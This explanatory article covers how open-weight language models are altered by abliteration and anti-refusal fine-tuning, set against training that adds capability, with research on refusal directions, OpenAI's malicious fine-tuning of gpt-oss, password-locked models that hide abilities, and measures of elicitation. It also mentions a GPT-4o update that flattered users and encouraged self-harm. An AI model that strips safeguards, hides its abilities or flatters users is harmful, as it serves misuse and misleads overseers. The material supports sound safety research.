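# Removing refusals versus adding capability when released AI models are modified

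## Two ways to change a released model

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its output. Anyone with the hardware can download, run and alter it. Two kinds of alteration are relevant to misuse. The first stops the model from refusing requests, which exposes abilities it already had. The second trains or equips the model to do something it could not do before.

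Removing refusals and adding capability can look the same from outside, because either way the modified model helps someone who asks about a weapon or a computer attack. The difference is whether the model could already give that help before it was modified. If it could, the developer released that capability with the weights, and the refusals only hid it. Otherwise, the developer supplied a starting point, and the rest came from someone else's data, money and skill. Many real cases will be a mixture, and only tests can show how much of the help the modifier added.

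### Where knowledge and refusals come from

Most of these models are large language models, which produce text in reply to text. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare, divides the development of such a model into stages, two of which matter here.

In pretraining, the developer feeds the model a huge amount of text over weeks or months. When the model predicts the text wrongly, the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly, and by the end of the run the weights hold a great deal of information about language and the world. (Saying that a model "knows" something is shorthand for saying that its weights produce the right answer to a suitable question.) The resulting base model has no consistent way of responding to people. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions of the same sort.

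Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. One technique is fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. Another is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's good outputs on a task and penalises bad ones, adjusting its weights to make good outputs more likely. Developers use these techniques to train a model to follow instructions and to refuse, which means declining requests it classes as harmful.

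OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI first filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the pretraining text to try to limit what the model could know. OpenAI later trained the model to refuse unsafe requests, which governed what it would provide.

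There is some evidence that capability and refusal are different things inside a model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which models acquired most of their core knowledge during pretraining, and others in which researchers found that knowledge hard to remove afterwards. It also compares attempts to make models safer by filtering the training text. Filtering out a whole scientific or engineering domain seems to leave a gap that survives later tampering fairly well. Filtering aimed at simple tendencies, such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests, does not have this lasting effect. Results are mixed even for knowledge, since the filtering of gpt-oss appears to have achieved little, but the contrast is what one would expect if knowledge is more deeply embedded in a model than refusal.

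Post-training shapes a model's conduct, but it also makes the model more capable. Bengio and colleagues attribute a growing share of recent progress to it, with large gains in mathematics and coding. Developers use fine-tuning for both purposes, so knowing that somebody fine-tuned a downloaded model is not enough to tell whether they changed its conduct or its capability.

### What publishing the weights changes

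A closed model stays on computers that its provider controls, and people use it through a website or a programming interface. The provider can screen requests and answers with separate filters, close the accounts of people who misuse the service, and withdraw a model that turns out badly. Casper and colleagues give two examples from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do this for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Hosting sites can take a model down, but neither they nor OpenAI can delete the copies already on private machines.

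Developers can publish filters alongside the weights, but whoever runs the model can leave them out. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in joint guidance that safeguards run by a provider "are no longer universally enforceable" once other organisations hold the weights, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). Refusal is the one common safeguard included in every copy, because it is part of the weights. A user can sometimes get round it with a cleverly worded prompt (a "jailbreak"), on open and closed models alike, but only someone who can alter the weights can remove it.

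Some providers of closed models let customers fine-tune them; Bengio and colleagues give GPT-5 as an example. But the training runs on the provider's machines, where the provider can inspect it.

Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A person who downloads an open-weight model gets the product of that kind of spending without repeating it. Wallace and colleagues assumed that an attacker would be a technically expert group that could not have produced a model like gpt-oss on its own but could afford a good deal of extra training on top of it. Most of what such a group's final model can do will be inherited from the original, but it is an open question whether that includes the dangerous capabilities.

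### Refusal removal and capability gain

Refusal removal is any change that stops a model refusing and is not meant to teach it anything new. It has many lawful uses. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) object that ordinary models refuse many legitimate questions from soldiers because the questions concern violence, terrorism or military technology. They tested 31 public models and three military ones on questions written by veterans of the US Army and special forces. If a model refuses to explain to a soldier how an enemy's weapon works, removing its refusals gives the soldier the answer it could already have produced. That answer may be wrong, since the change does not make the model a better source on weapons. FitzGerald and colleagues therefore set two targets, zero refusals and the highest possible accuracy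 on military tasks, and argue for deeper specialised training to reach them.

There are two main ways to remove refusals from a released model. Abliteration edits the weights directly, without further training. Anti-refusal training is further training that rewards compliance, the reverse of what the developer did. Researchers often call a model trained this way "helpful-only".

A capability gain is an increase in what a model can do beyond the abilities it already had but did not show. Developers can produce such a gain when they adapt open-weight models to minority languages with little text online, a practice Bengio and colleagues mention. A model trained on almost no text in a language cannot translate into it, even if it never refuses a request. When speakers of the language fine-tune the model on their own texts, they add the missing ability.

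Another of their examples, fine-tuning a model to take medical notes, is less clear. The model may already have been able to write decent notes when given careful instructions, and the training may only have made it do so reliably. Researchers call something a model can do or knows, but does not show in ordinary use, a latent capability. Elicitation means bringing it out through prompting, training or tools. Refusal removal is only one form of elicitation, so a higher score after training does not in itself prove a capability gain. Researchers also use the term inconsistently. Wallace and colleagues describe their whole project as an attempt to "elicit" maximum capabilities, though part of it involved teaching the model new material.

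Suppose a released model answers 5 of 100 dangerous questions correctly and refuses the rest. After its refusals are removed, it answers 60 correctly, and after further specialised training it answers 70. The refusals were therefore hiding at least 55 correct answers, and the specialised training added at most 10, since the model may already have been able to answer some of those 10. Someone who saw only the first and last scores would credit the modifier with adding all 65 correct answers.

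Removing a model's refusals can also yield nothing useful. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a technical report on an open model, describes a test in which the developers abliterated their own release candidates and asked them about dual-use and military knowledge. Neither the ordinary versions nor the abliterated ones gave any useful information in the cases the developers analysed. A more searching set of test cases might have turned something up. Still, the result illustrates that removing refusals doesn't produce useful information on a subject if the model has none to give.

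Modifiers can also give a model new information without changing its weights. In retrieval, a system fetches documents or search results and adds them to the model's input before it answers. The model can then use facts it never learned, so retrieved text is a third possible source of a dangerous answer, besides the original weights and any later training.

A single modification can change both a model's refusals and its abilities. When Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology, they mixed anti-refusal data with the biological material, and they attribute the higher scores partly to each. A company may also remove refusals without meaning to. According to the Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance, fine-tuning a model, merging it with another or compressing it can weaken its protections while leaving its performance on tasks intact. Wallace and colleagues point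 out that dangerous skill can likewise be a by-product of training a model in general science or defensive computer security.

### How researchers measure the danger

Much of the evidence concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Researchers are reluctant to publish tests made of real weapons questions, and a model with its refusals in place may decline to answer them. They often use proxy benchmarks instead, which consist of harmless questions chosen because skill on them tracks skill at a dangerous task. One benchmark Wallace and colleagues used tests whether a model can find mistakes in biological laboratory protocols. For computer security, they used capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to break into a practice system to find hidden text.

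Proxy benchmarks can also help distinguish removed refusals from added capability. Wallace and colleagues saw substantial refusal on only one of their main biology tests, the one that asked openly about threats. If the released model already answers a test freely, removing refusals should change its score very little, so a higher score after training likely has some other cause. The score doesn't show whether skill on the proxy carries over to the dangerous task.

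Uplift is how much further a person gets toward a harmful goal with a model than with other available means, such as a search engine, whereas a test score describes only the model. Bengio and colleagues define an uplift study as a comparison between people who have the model and people who have only some baseline. Such studies are large. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes one in which 527 people without specialist knowledge drew up attack plans across all four CBRN domains, and 67 specialists judged the plans. Nobody carried out the plans, so even in this study the researchers measured only their quality and had to guess what would happen in practice.

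Risk is commonly stated as either marginal or absolute. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other sources already allow, so, like uplift, it depends on what else is available. Absolute risk is the total. A new open-weight model that is only as capable as those already in circulation has a marginal risk close to zero, even if all of them are dangerous. Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because they reasoned that little can be done about an open-weight model after release. They also warned against relying on marginal risk alone, because a series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any one of them looking like a large step.

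### The distinction in the literature

Writers on open-weight models often mention the two changes together without discussing how they differ. Casper and colleagues, for instance, write that users can tamper with a model "to remove safeguards or add harmful capabilities", and then discuss defences against both under the heading of tampering. This is reasonable for their purpose because they are looking for defences that survive any modification.

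Wallace and colleagues distinguish between removing a model's refusals and adding to its capabilities. They objected that developers of open-weight models had been estimating harm by measuring how often the released version refused unsafe prompts, even though a determined attacker would not use that version. So before OpenAI published gpt-oss, they trained it to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and computer security, which they called malicious fine-tuning. They describe two threats of this kind. In "anti-refusal training", a malicious actor trains the model to stop following OpenAI's refusal policies, as people had already done with many other open models. In "domain-specific capability training", a more sophisticated actor also trains the model in the dangerous field itself. The team reported results for a version with only its refusals removed beside those for the specially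 trained versions, which lets readers examine what each change contributed.

Hadley's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) draws a related distinction in counter-terrorism, between whether a model possesses dangerous knowledge and whether it will give that knowledge to someone with terrorist intent. He argues that capability sets the upper limit of the threat, while disposition, the model's readiness to comply, determines how much of that capability a user can reach. Hadley directs the organisation behind the 27-model test announced in July in Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), and he wants such tests to score disposition and uplift separately. He argues that a model that agrees to help but answers badly has a different fault from one that refuses reliably, and needs a different remedy.

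Hadley's pair of terms differs slightly from OpenAI's. He distinguishes two properties of a model, whereas Wallace and colleagues distinguish two things a person can do to one. With modified models, Hadley is concerned about people who strip the guardrails and so gain access to everything below the limit. He expects the limit to rise as developers release more capable models. His argument does not cover the second of OpenAI's two threats, that a modifier might raise the limit by training the model in a field where it was weak.

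## What refusal is and what removing it leaves

Training a model to refuse changes its weights only enough to produce refusals. The model has to recognize certain kinds of requests and start its reply with something like "I'm sorry". This doesn't require removing any knowledge of chemistry, so a model that refuses questions about nerve agents will usually still have whatever it learned about them earlier.

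Several studies suggest that this sort of training changes little. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically puts a thin "wrapper" over the capabilities a model already has. The capabilities seem to have changed, but a little more fine-tuning on a relevant task brings them back. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites two similar results. In one, a model trained to be less toxic had learned to bypass its toxic capability, which was still there. In the other, safety training made a minimal change to the weights, diverting unsafe requests from their normal processing. Young also cites an estimate that only about 3 per cent of a model's weights are critical to its safety behaviour.

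### Refusal inside the model

As a model processes a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A "direction" in that space is a pattern in the numbers that can be strong or weak.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models, the largest with 72 billion weights. In each they found one direction that controlled refusal. Suppressing it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Google's Gemma 7B normally listed benefits such as flexibility and relief from back pain. With the direction strengthened, it refused and said yoga could be dangerous, although it had the same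 information about yoga as before.

The team also examined a jailbreak on one small model and found that adding a meaningless string of characters to a harmful request weakened the same direction. Jailbreak prompts and changes to the weights may therefore disable the same mechanism, although one model and one string are thin evidence.

Arditi and colleagues warned that they did not know what the direction represented, and that it might be "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes a 2025 experiment in which Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for the harmfulness of a request and for refusing it. Jailbreaks could suppress the refusal direction while leaving the harmfulness direction in place. A model that answers a dangerous question may therefore still represent the question internally as dangerous, which fits the view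 that removing refusals takes very little out of the model.

The idea that a single direction controls refusal has less support. *Minionese* also describes work by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), who found families of directions that can each control refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 categories of request that models decline or should handle with care, including help with crime, questions too vague to answer, and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The categories had distinct directions, some almost unrelated. Yet strengthening any one of these directions raised refusals by a similar amount, on both harmful and harmless requests. The refusals differed mainly in their wording, which ranged from moral objections to expressions of confusion.

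The difference was larger when Joad and colleagues suppressed the direction for safety refusals. Those refusals collapsed, but the models still declined roughly 30 to 50 per cent of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond them. The two kinds of refusal seem to share some mechanisms but not all. The three models had only 7 to 9 billion weights, and larger ones may work differently. The paper also cites a 2024 finding that base models refuse a fair number of requests before any safety training, so post-training probably strengthens a tendency that models acquire in pretraining.

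How completely refusals can be removed depends on the model and the method. Young applied several methods to five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer release, and tested the modified models on 972 harmful prompts. One method left OLMo-2-32B refusing 3.6 per cent of them and its successor, Olmo-3.1-32B, refusing 65.0 per cent. With a different method, the newer Gemma refused 0.6 per cent and the older one 26.6 per cent. These figures come mostly from single runs under a fixed budget, and lower refusal rates are possible. Someone had already published a version of Olmo-3.1-32B that refused 0.7 per cent.

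Researchers have also tried to make refusal harder to separate from the rest of the model. Young cites a defence that trains a model to give longer refusals, which spreads the refusal signal over more of the reply. Abliteration then reduced refusals by at most 10 per cent, against 70 to 80 per cent in ordinary models. Abliteration still succeeded 79 to 98 per cent of the time against other defences, which were designed to withstand fine-tuning. The separation between refusal and knowledge thus depends on how developers train models, and a better method might reduce it.

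### Four kinds of model

A model can have either knowledge or refusal without the other. The table shows the four combinations for a single dangerous question.

| Model | Reply before modification | What refusal removal changes |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable and refusing | A refusal | The model gives the correct answer it already had |
| Knowledgeable and compliant | A correct answer | Almost nothing, because the answer was already available |
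| Ignorant and refusing | A refusal | The model gives a vague or wrong answer |
| Ignorant and compliant | A vague or wrong answer | Nothing, because there is no refusal to remove |

Warnings about abliteration usually concern the knowledgeable model that refuses, where the modification makes a real difference to the user.

Few developers release a model that complies with every request, but many models comply with a good number of harmful ones. Mistral-Small-2409 refused only 55.7 per cent of Young's harmful prompts before anyone edited it. For the rest, users could get whatever the model knew without removing its refusals.

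When a model refuses a question, a tester cannot tell whether it could have answered usefully. Removing the refusals makes it possible to find out, but only by reading the answers, because the number of refusals would fall equally whether or not the model had the knowledge. The abliterated versions of Apertus, for example, gave no useful military information.

The ignorant, compliant model is the hardest of the four to judge. O'Brien and colleagues built something close to it. They filtered documents about hazardous biology out of a training set, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the remaining text. The stricter filter removed 8 to 9 per cent of the documents. On biology questions shown without a list of possible answers, the filtered models did about as well as guessing, while their scores outside biology held up. The models also had no trained refusals, because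 the team gave them no chat training. Such a model will produce some continuation of a question about altering a virus, but changing its refusals cannot make that continuation correct. Somebody would have to train it on the biology or put the relevant text in its prompt.

On a test that counts refusals, a model that doesn't refuse but lacks the knowledge to help looks worse than a knowledgeable model that still refuses, although the knowledgeable one could give real help once its refusals were removed, which is easy to do. Automatic judges of harmful content do not fully solve this problem. In Young's main comparison, one judge classed 75.1 per cent of the edited models' non-refusing replies as harmful, but that label does not establish that the instructions in a reply would work.

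The grid also simplifies real models. A model can contain detailed information about explosives but little about viruses, and on most subjects it will contain only part of the answer. Removing refusals then exposes a mixture of correct and invented material, and an untrained user may be unable to tell which is which.

### Side effects on general ability

An edit that removed only refusals would leave a model's other scores unchanged. Arditi and colleagues came close to this in 2024. They checked for changes with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects; GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems; and TruthfulQA, which has questions on topics such as misinformation and conspiracy theories.

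Two later comparisons produced a wider spread of results. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) tests four publicly available tools on 16 models, but has scores from before and after editing for only three models and three tools. Young's 2026 study covers 42 edited versions of ten models and uses five tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and programming.

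| Study | Models | Test | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | Largest model in each of five families, 7 to 72 billion weights | MMLU | −1.4 to +0.1 |
| | | GSM8K | −0.7 to +1.5 |
| | | TruthfulQA | −3.5 to −1.0 |
| Young, 2025 | Three models, 7 to 9 billion weights | MMLU | −1.6 to 0.0 |
| | | GSM8K | −18.8 to +1.5 |
| Young, 2026 | Ten models, 4 to 32 billion weights | Average of five tests | −4.2 to +0.9 |

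Most of these changes are small enough to be noise, but the loss of 18.8 points is too large for that. One tool's edit lowered Yi-1.5-9B's mathematics score from 70.9 to 52.1 per cent. The same model scored 72.4 per cent after another tool edited it, so refusals could be removed without this damage. Young suggests that refusal and mathematical reasoning may overlap inside some models. That is possible, but the second tool's result is at least as strong a reason to think the first tool's edit was clumsy.

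The 2026 study includes a more extreme case outside the 42 versions in the table. Young adjusted one of the methods to suit the internal design of certain models. On Gemma-4-31B, the adjusted method removed more refusals than the original, but the model's average score dropped by 21.4 points and its score on one programming test dropped by 53.0. An entirely different method had left that model refusing almost nothing, with a loss of no more than 4.2 points. Four of the public abliterated models that Young tested refused less than the best of his own versions, and their average scores stayed within a point of the original models' averages.

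Someone who abliterates a model may not notice such damage. The tool Young used in 2026 estimates side effects from the first token, or fragment of a word, in the model's replies to harmless prompts. He found no correlation between this estimate and the change in capability, though a measure based on whole answers tracked that change better.

The side effects show no clear pattern by model size. The models whose scores moved most in the 2024 study had 7 and 34 billion weights, and the largest losses in Young's two studies were in models with 9 and 31 billion. The combination of method and model seems to matter more. None of the three studies measured side effects in a model with more than 72 billion weights, so they provide little evidence about the largest open-weight releases.

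General benchmarks also miss some changes. TruthfulQA scores fell in every model family that Arditi and colleagues tested, and they note that earlier work found the same effect from anti-refusal training. They attribute the drop to the questions being close to subjects that models are trained to refuse. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) reports an experiment on a task with nothing to censor, in which the original models made 10,800 decisions and never refused. The abliterated versions, from two model families, made more optimistic decisions, justified them at greater length and used fewer words expressing uncertainty. Expressed confidence rose in one family and fell in the other. These results suggest that abliteration changes more than whether a model refuses.

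### Whether refusal removal can add capability

Removing refusals barely raises a model's scores on tests that the original did not refuse, which suggests that it teaches the model little. The largest gain on GSM8K in Young's 2025 study was 1.5 points, about equal to the test's standard error. In a security study he cites in the later paper, suppressing one direction raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but raised the score for task skill only from 0.46 to 0.50. He also cites work on abliterated programming models that agreed to insert vulnerabilities into code, but their size limited how often they succeeded. OpenAI's anti-refusal version of gpt-oss offers a similar comparison in biology.

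People may find an abliterated model more useful even though it has learned nothing new. In Young's 2026 study, refusals of harmless prompts fell significantly in 41 of the 42 edited versions. For example, an edited model might answer a question about killing a computer process that the original refused.

Bypassing a model's refusals can also fail to restore all of its original ability. Researchers have tested this by training models to refuse questions on harmless subjects, where they could safely mark the answers, and then jailbreaking them. Accuracy fell by up to 92 per cent, according to Young's review. This figure for jailbreaks does not apply directly to edits of the weights, but it does make a poor answer from a model whose refusals have been bypassed weak evidence that the model lacked the knowledge.

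A harder case for the claim is a model that holds back without openly refusing, perhaps by giving a thin or muddled answer. A tester would think the model was complying but lacked the knowledge, so if a modification then improved its answers, the improvement would look like new capability. O'Brien and colleagues produced an example with circuit breaking, a form of training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. Models treated this way did badly on the biology questions, but when the team fine-tuned them on general text unrelated to biology, the suppression quickly stopped working. The same fine-tuning did not improve the answers of models that had never been trained on the biology. The text could not have taught the missing answers, so the treated models must have had that knowledge all along.

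Young describes another defence, designed on the assumption that people will remove refusals, in which the model answers most hazardous requests with false information. If someone removed only the refusals, such a model would comply but still mislead the user. Neither example shows that ordinary released models covertly perform below their ability, and the abliteration comparisons were not designed to detect this. If some do, a rise in their scores after refusal removal would reflect elicitation of ability they already had rather than a gain in capability.

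Hedging causes a similar confusion. Suppose a model gives a correct answer surrounded by warnings and doubts, and after abliteration gives the same answer plainly. The second version is easier to follow, and a grader may mark it higher, though it contains no more information. If the original answer was a guess, removing the doubts makes it worse, because the reader is no longer warned that it may be wrong. The drop in uncertain language reported in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* is therefore not clearly an improvement.

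Some hedging remains after refusals are removed. When Young checked 900 replies from abliterated models in 2025, a keyword count classed 72.2 per cent as compliant, while a trained classifier classed 95.7 per cent as compliant. Most of the disagreement came from replies that kept a disclaimer but still answered the question.

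## Telling unlocked knowledge from taught knowledge

A higher score after fine-tuning doesn't show whether the training unlocked knowledge the model already had or taught it something new, because the model would have scored low beforehand either way. Researchers have therefore looked at how the model got from the lower score to the higher one.

Telling unlocked knowledge from taught knowledge first requires a more exact definition of a latent capability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as "exhibiting" a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of questions, and "possessing" it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt can ask the model to answer as a professional translator, but it can't supply the ability itself, for example by including a French–English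 dictionary.

This definition makes it hard to prove that a model lacks a capability, since there may be a better prompt that nobody has tried. It also leaves out abilities that can't be prompted but would emerge with a little fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that people with access to the weights could exploit these abilities, so the definition is too narrow for open-weight models.

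### How quickly the model learns

Some early evidence came from artificial models whose abilities the researchers knew exactly. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote a small program into a model's weights that counted how often one letter appeared in a string. They then fine-tuned the model to count a different letter. In some of the training data, the new letter always appeared a fixed number of times more than the old one, so the model could get the right answer by counting the old letter and adding the difference.

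The added step is a simple example of the "wrapper" described earlier. Jain and colleagues could often restore the original behaviour by deleting a few weights. Further training on some of the original data also restored it quickly, both in these artificial models and in language models trained on simple stories.

Other researchers had shown that a little fine-tuning undoes safety training in real chat models. But Greenblatt and colleagues point out that it was unclear whether the fine-tuning in those studies had exposed a hidden ability or taught it again. To avoid this ambiguity, they hid abilities on purpose. They trained models with about 7 billion weights to answer well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a weaker model. Then they tried to recover the ability without the password.

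On tasks with long answers, such as writing a program or solving a maths problem, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice exam MMLU required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter carries much less information than a full worked answer.

The recovery also spread beyond the subject of the examples. Training on one area of mathematics unlocked the others, and the team found similar transfer between mathematics and programming. Unlocking could spread even when different subjects had different passwords, although on MMLU the extent varied by subject. This spread is arguably better evidence of unlocking than speed is, because examples about algebra are unlikely to have taught a model to program.

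Slow learning is harder to interpret. When Greenblatt and colleagues used examples written by a weaker model, the model's performance often stayed well below its hidden ability, however many examples they used. They think this weakens the conclusions of an evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned its Claude 3 model on answers from an earlier Claude to look for dangerous abilities. If the examples are poor, a failure to improve is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability.

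The team also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers without supplying good examples. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming, where the locked model sometimes succeeded on its own. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated such a weak model that it gave few correct answers to reward.

A password lock is probably simpler than whatever hides an ability in an ordinary model. On most tasks, the locking also trained the model to imitate a specially trained expert version when given the password, which may have made the skill unusually easy to recover. In a toy experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards, though still only a small amount.

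Fast learning does not always mean unlocking either, since a model can learn one new fact from one example. We have to compare how much the model improves with how much it has been shown, so we need a way to measure how much it has been shown.

### How much information the training supplies

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure, in bits, how much information a model takes from its training data. They start from how surprising each correct answer is to the model, which is −log₂ p bits if the model gives that answer a probability of p. The surprise is 2 bits for a blind guess among four options, 1 bit for a coin toss and 0 bits for a certainty.

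They explain the measure with two people, Alice and Bob, who start with identical copies of a model. Both have the training questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends the answers to Bob one at a time, in a code based on the model's current predictions that uses fewer bits for more probable answers. After each answer, both train their copies on it in the same way. By the end, Bob has a trained model identical to Alice's, and the total number of bits she has sent is the description length of the answers.

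Some of those bits will have been noise, or details of particular questions that don't help with others. Donoway and colleagues therefore subtract what the finished model would still need for the same number of new questions. The remainder is the excess description length (EDL):

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here n is the number of training answers, ℓ₁ is the model's loss on the first answer before training on it, ℓ₂ is its loss on the second, and so on. The loss is higher when the model gives the answer a lower probability. L is the finished model's average loss on new questions of the same kind. If the training answers were random, the loss would be as high at the end as at the start, and the EDL would be about zero however long the training went on.

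An example shows how the measure separates unlocking from teaching. Suppose a task covers eight countries. Each question names a country and four of its cities: the capital, the largest, the oldest and the northernmost. These are always four different cities, and the right answer is always the capital. One model has learned all the facts about the cities, but not which of the four kinds of city is the right answer. A second model has learned that the right answer is the capital, but hasn't learned any of the eight capitals. Both start by giving each city equal probability, so both score 25 per cent, and the first answer has a surprisal of 2 bits for each model.

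That first answer shows the first model what the task is, and it gets every later answer right. Training it on all eight countries therefore takes 2 bits for the first answer and none for the rest. The second model learns one capital at a time, and each new answer takes 2 bits, just as the first did, for a total of 16 bits. L is zero for both models after training, so the first model's EDL is 2 bits and the second's is 16 bits.

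| Answers seen | EDL, unlocked model | Per answer | EDL, taught model | Per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 − (1 × 0) = 2 | 2 | 2 − (1 × 1.75) = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2 − (4 × 0) = 2 | 0.5 | 8 − (4 × 1) = 4 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 − (8 × 0) = 2 | 0.25 | 16 − (8 × 0) = 16 | 2 |

Both models finish with perfect scores, but the taught one needs eight times as much information. The per-answer figure falls for the unlocked model because each further answer adds nothing. For the taught model, it rises until the model has seen every country, after which repeats would make it fall too. Donoway and colleagues propose these two patterns as signatures of elicitation and teaching.

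The experiments so far support them. *Bits That Count* (2026) applies the measure to several model families on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. In many cases a few bits from a single example unlocked a large part of a model's maximum performance, while teaching a model to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more bits. Donoway and colleagues also report that when they first taught a model a skill such as multiplication, a later task that relied on it needed roughly 10 to 100 times less information. This is good evidence for the method because the researchers deliberately changed what the model knew, and the measurements changed accordingly.

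Another approach limits how many weights training can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights could close up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95 per cent of it. If each weight is 32 bits, 100 weights can hold at most 400 bytes, about a few sentences of text. That is far too little for a body of scientific knowledge, so when so few weights were trained, most of the recovered performance must have come from the rest of the model.

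EDL has several weaknesses as a test of dangerous knowledge. One is that teaching a model a small amount looks like unlocking. If the task in the example had covered one country instead of eight, both models would have needed 2 bits and been indistinguishable. A model that lacks a single crucial fact about a dangerous process could learn it with similarly few bits.

The measure is also an average over all the test questions, so learning a rule that saves 1 bit on 1 per cent of the questions improves the average by only 0.01 bits, even if that 1 per cent is what an attacker wants. An evaluator would therefore need a test set limited to the dangerous subject.

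Learning the expected layout of an answer can also look like unlocking knowledge. A model quickly picks up a phrase like "The answer is", which can make the per-answer figure fall early on, before any real teaching shows up. Donoway and colleagues advise scoring only the answer itself. They also warn that EDL depends on the training settings, and that they have so far worked it out only for supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from example answers. Extending it to reinforcement learning will take more work.

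### Whether the answer was already within reach

A third approach compares what the model can produce before and after training. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) call the set of behaviours that a model can produce with a realistic amount of effort its "accessible support". They call training elicitation if it only makes behaviours in that set more reliable, and creation if it brings new behaviours into the set. The word "realistic" matters because a language model gives almost any string of words some tiny probability, so without a limit on effort almost every behaviour would count as accessible.

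Their argument borrows the idea of free energy from physics. They describe training as a compromise between favouring the answers that the trainer wants and staying close to the original model. In their terms, training minimises

free energy = average energy + β × distance from the original model

Wanted answers have low energy, and β sets how heavily the training penalises any departure from the original model. At the best compromise, each answer's new probability is proportional to

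original probability × exp(−energy ÷ β)

In reinforcement learning, the energy is the negative of the reward. Because the formula multiplies the original probabilities, this training can make a rare answer common, but it can't produce an answer whose original probability was zero.

Li and Liu use a landscape to describe how hard a behaviour is to reach. A behaviour in a "basin", such as keeping to a format, turns up in ordinary use, and training only makes it more consistent. A behaviour in a "tail" is rare, but appears if someone asks the model for many answers. Both are within the accessible support.

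Other behaviours lie behind a "barrier". The model can produce them only by completing a series of unlikely intermediate steps, as in a long piece of reasoning or a task involving several tools, and asking it repeatedly seldom helps. Training can get a model past a barrier if it changes how the model produces its attempts, for instance through a search that keeps promising partial solutions. "Unsupported" behaviours are further out of reach, because the model has nothing to build on without new information or a different kind of training.

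Li and Liu therefore reject the common rule that supervised training brings out what a model already has while reinforcement learning creates something new. Supervised training copies examples, but these can come from any source, including a stronger model or a long search, and may contain things the original model would never have produced. Reinforcement learning often includes a strong penalty for moving away from the original model, and then it mainly changes how often the model produces answers it could already give. It can create capability when combined with search, tools or outside feedback, but Li and Liu credit those additions and not the reward alone.

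The password experiments support half of Li and Liu's claim, since reinforcement learning recovered abilities that the researchers had themselves hidden. But the free-energy account is only a theoretical argument so far. Li and Liu offer no experiments, and they say there is no single agreed way to measure accessible support, which changes with the number of attempts and how the tester samples them. Still, the account suggests a useful check, which is to sample the original model many times before crediting the training with anything new.

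### Three hard cases

A model might never refuse a certain technical question but answer it correctly only once in a thousand tries. Someone who asks 1,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one correct answer, and asking 3,000 times raises that to 95 per cent. Li and Liu place this answer in the tail of the model's outputs, so they class training that makes it common as elicitation. Under Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, the model would have the capability only if some reasonable prompt made it answer well.

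Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under the free-energy formula, training would raise the success rate from 0.1 per cent to about 13 per cent with β at 0.2, and to about 96 per cent with β at 0.1. A tester who had tried the original model only a few times would probably report a new capability.

Two things could change that verdict. First, if the question has a thousand equally plausible answers, one success in a thousand is only luck, and the model may know nothing about the subject. Second, the user has to find the correct answer among 999 wrong ones. If the answers are computer programs, the user may only need to run each one, but checking a laboratory procedure could take expertise or an experiment. Training that makes the right answer common would then greatly help a user who can't check, even if the training is correctly called elicitation.

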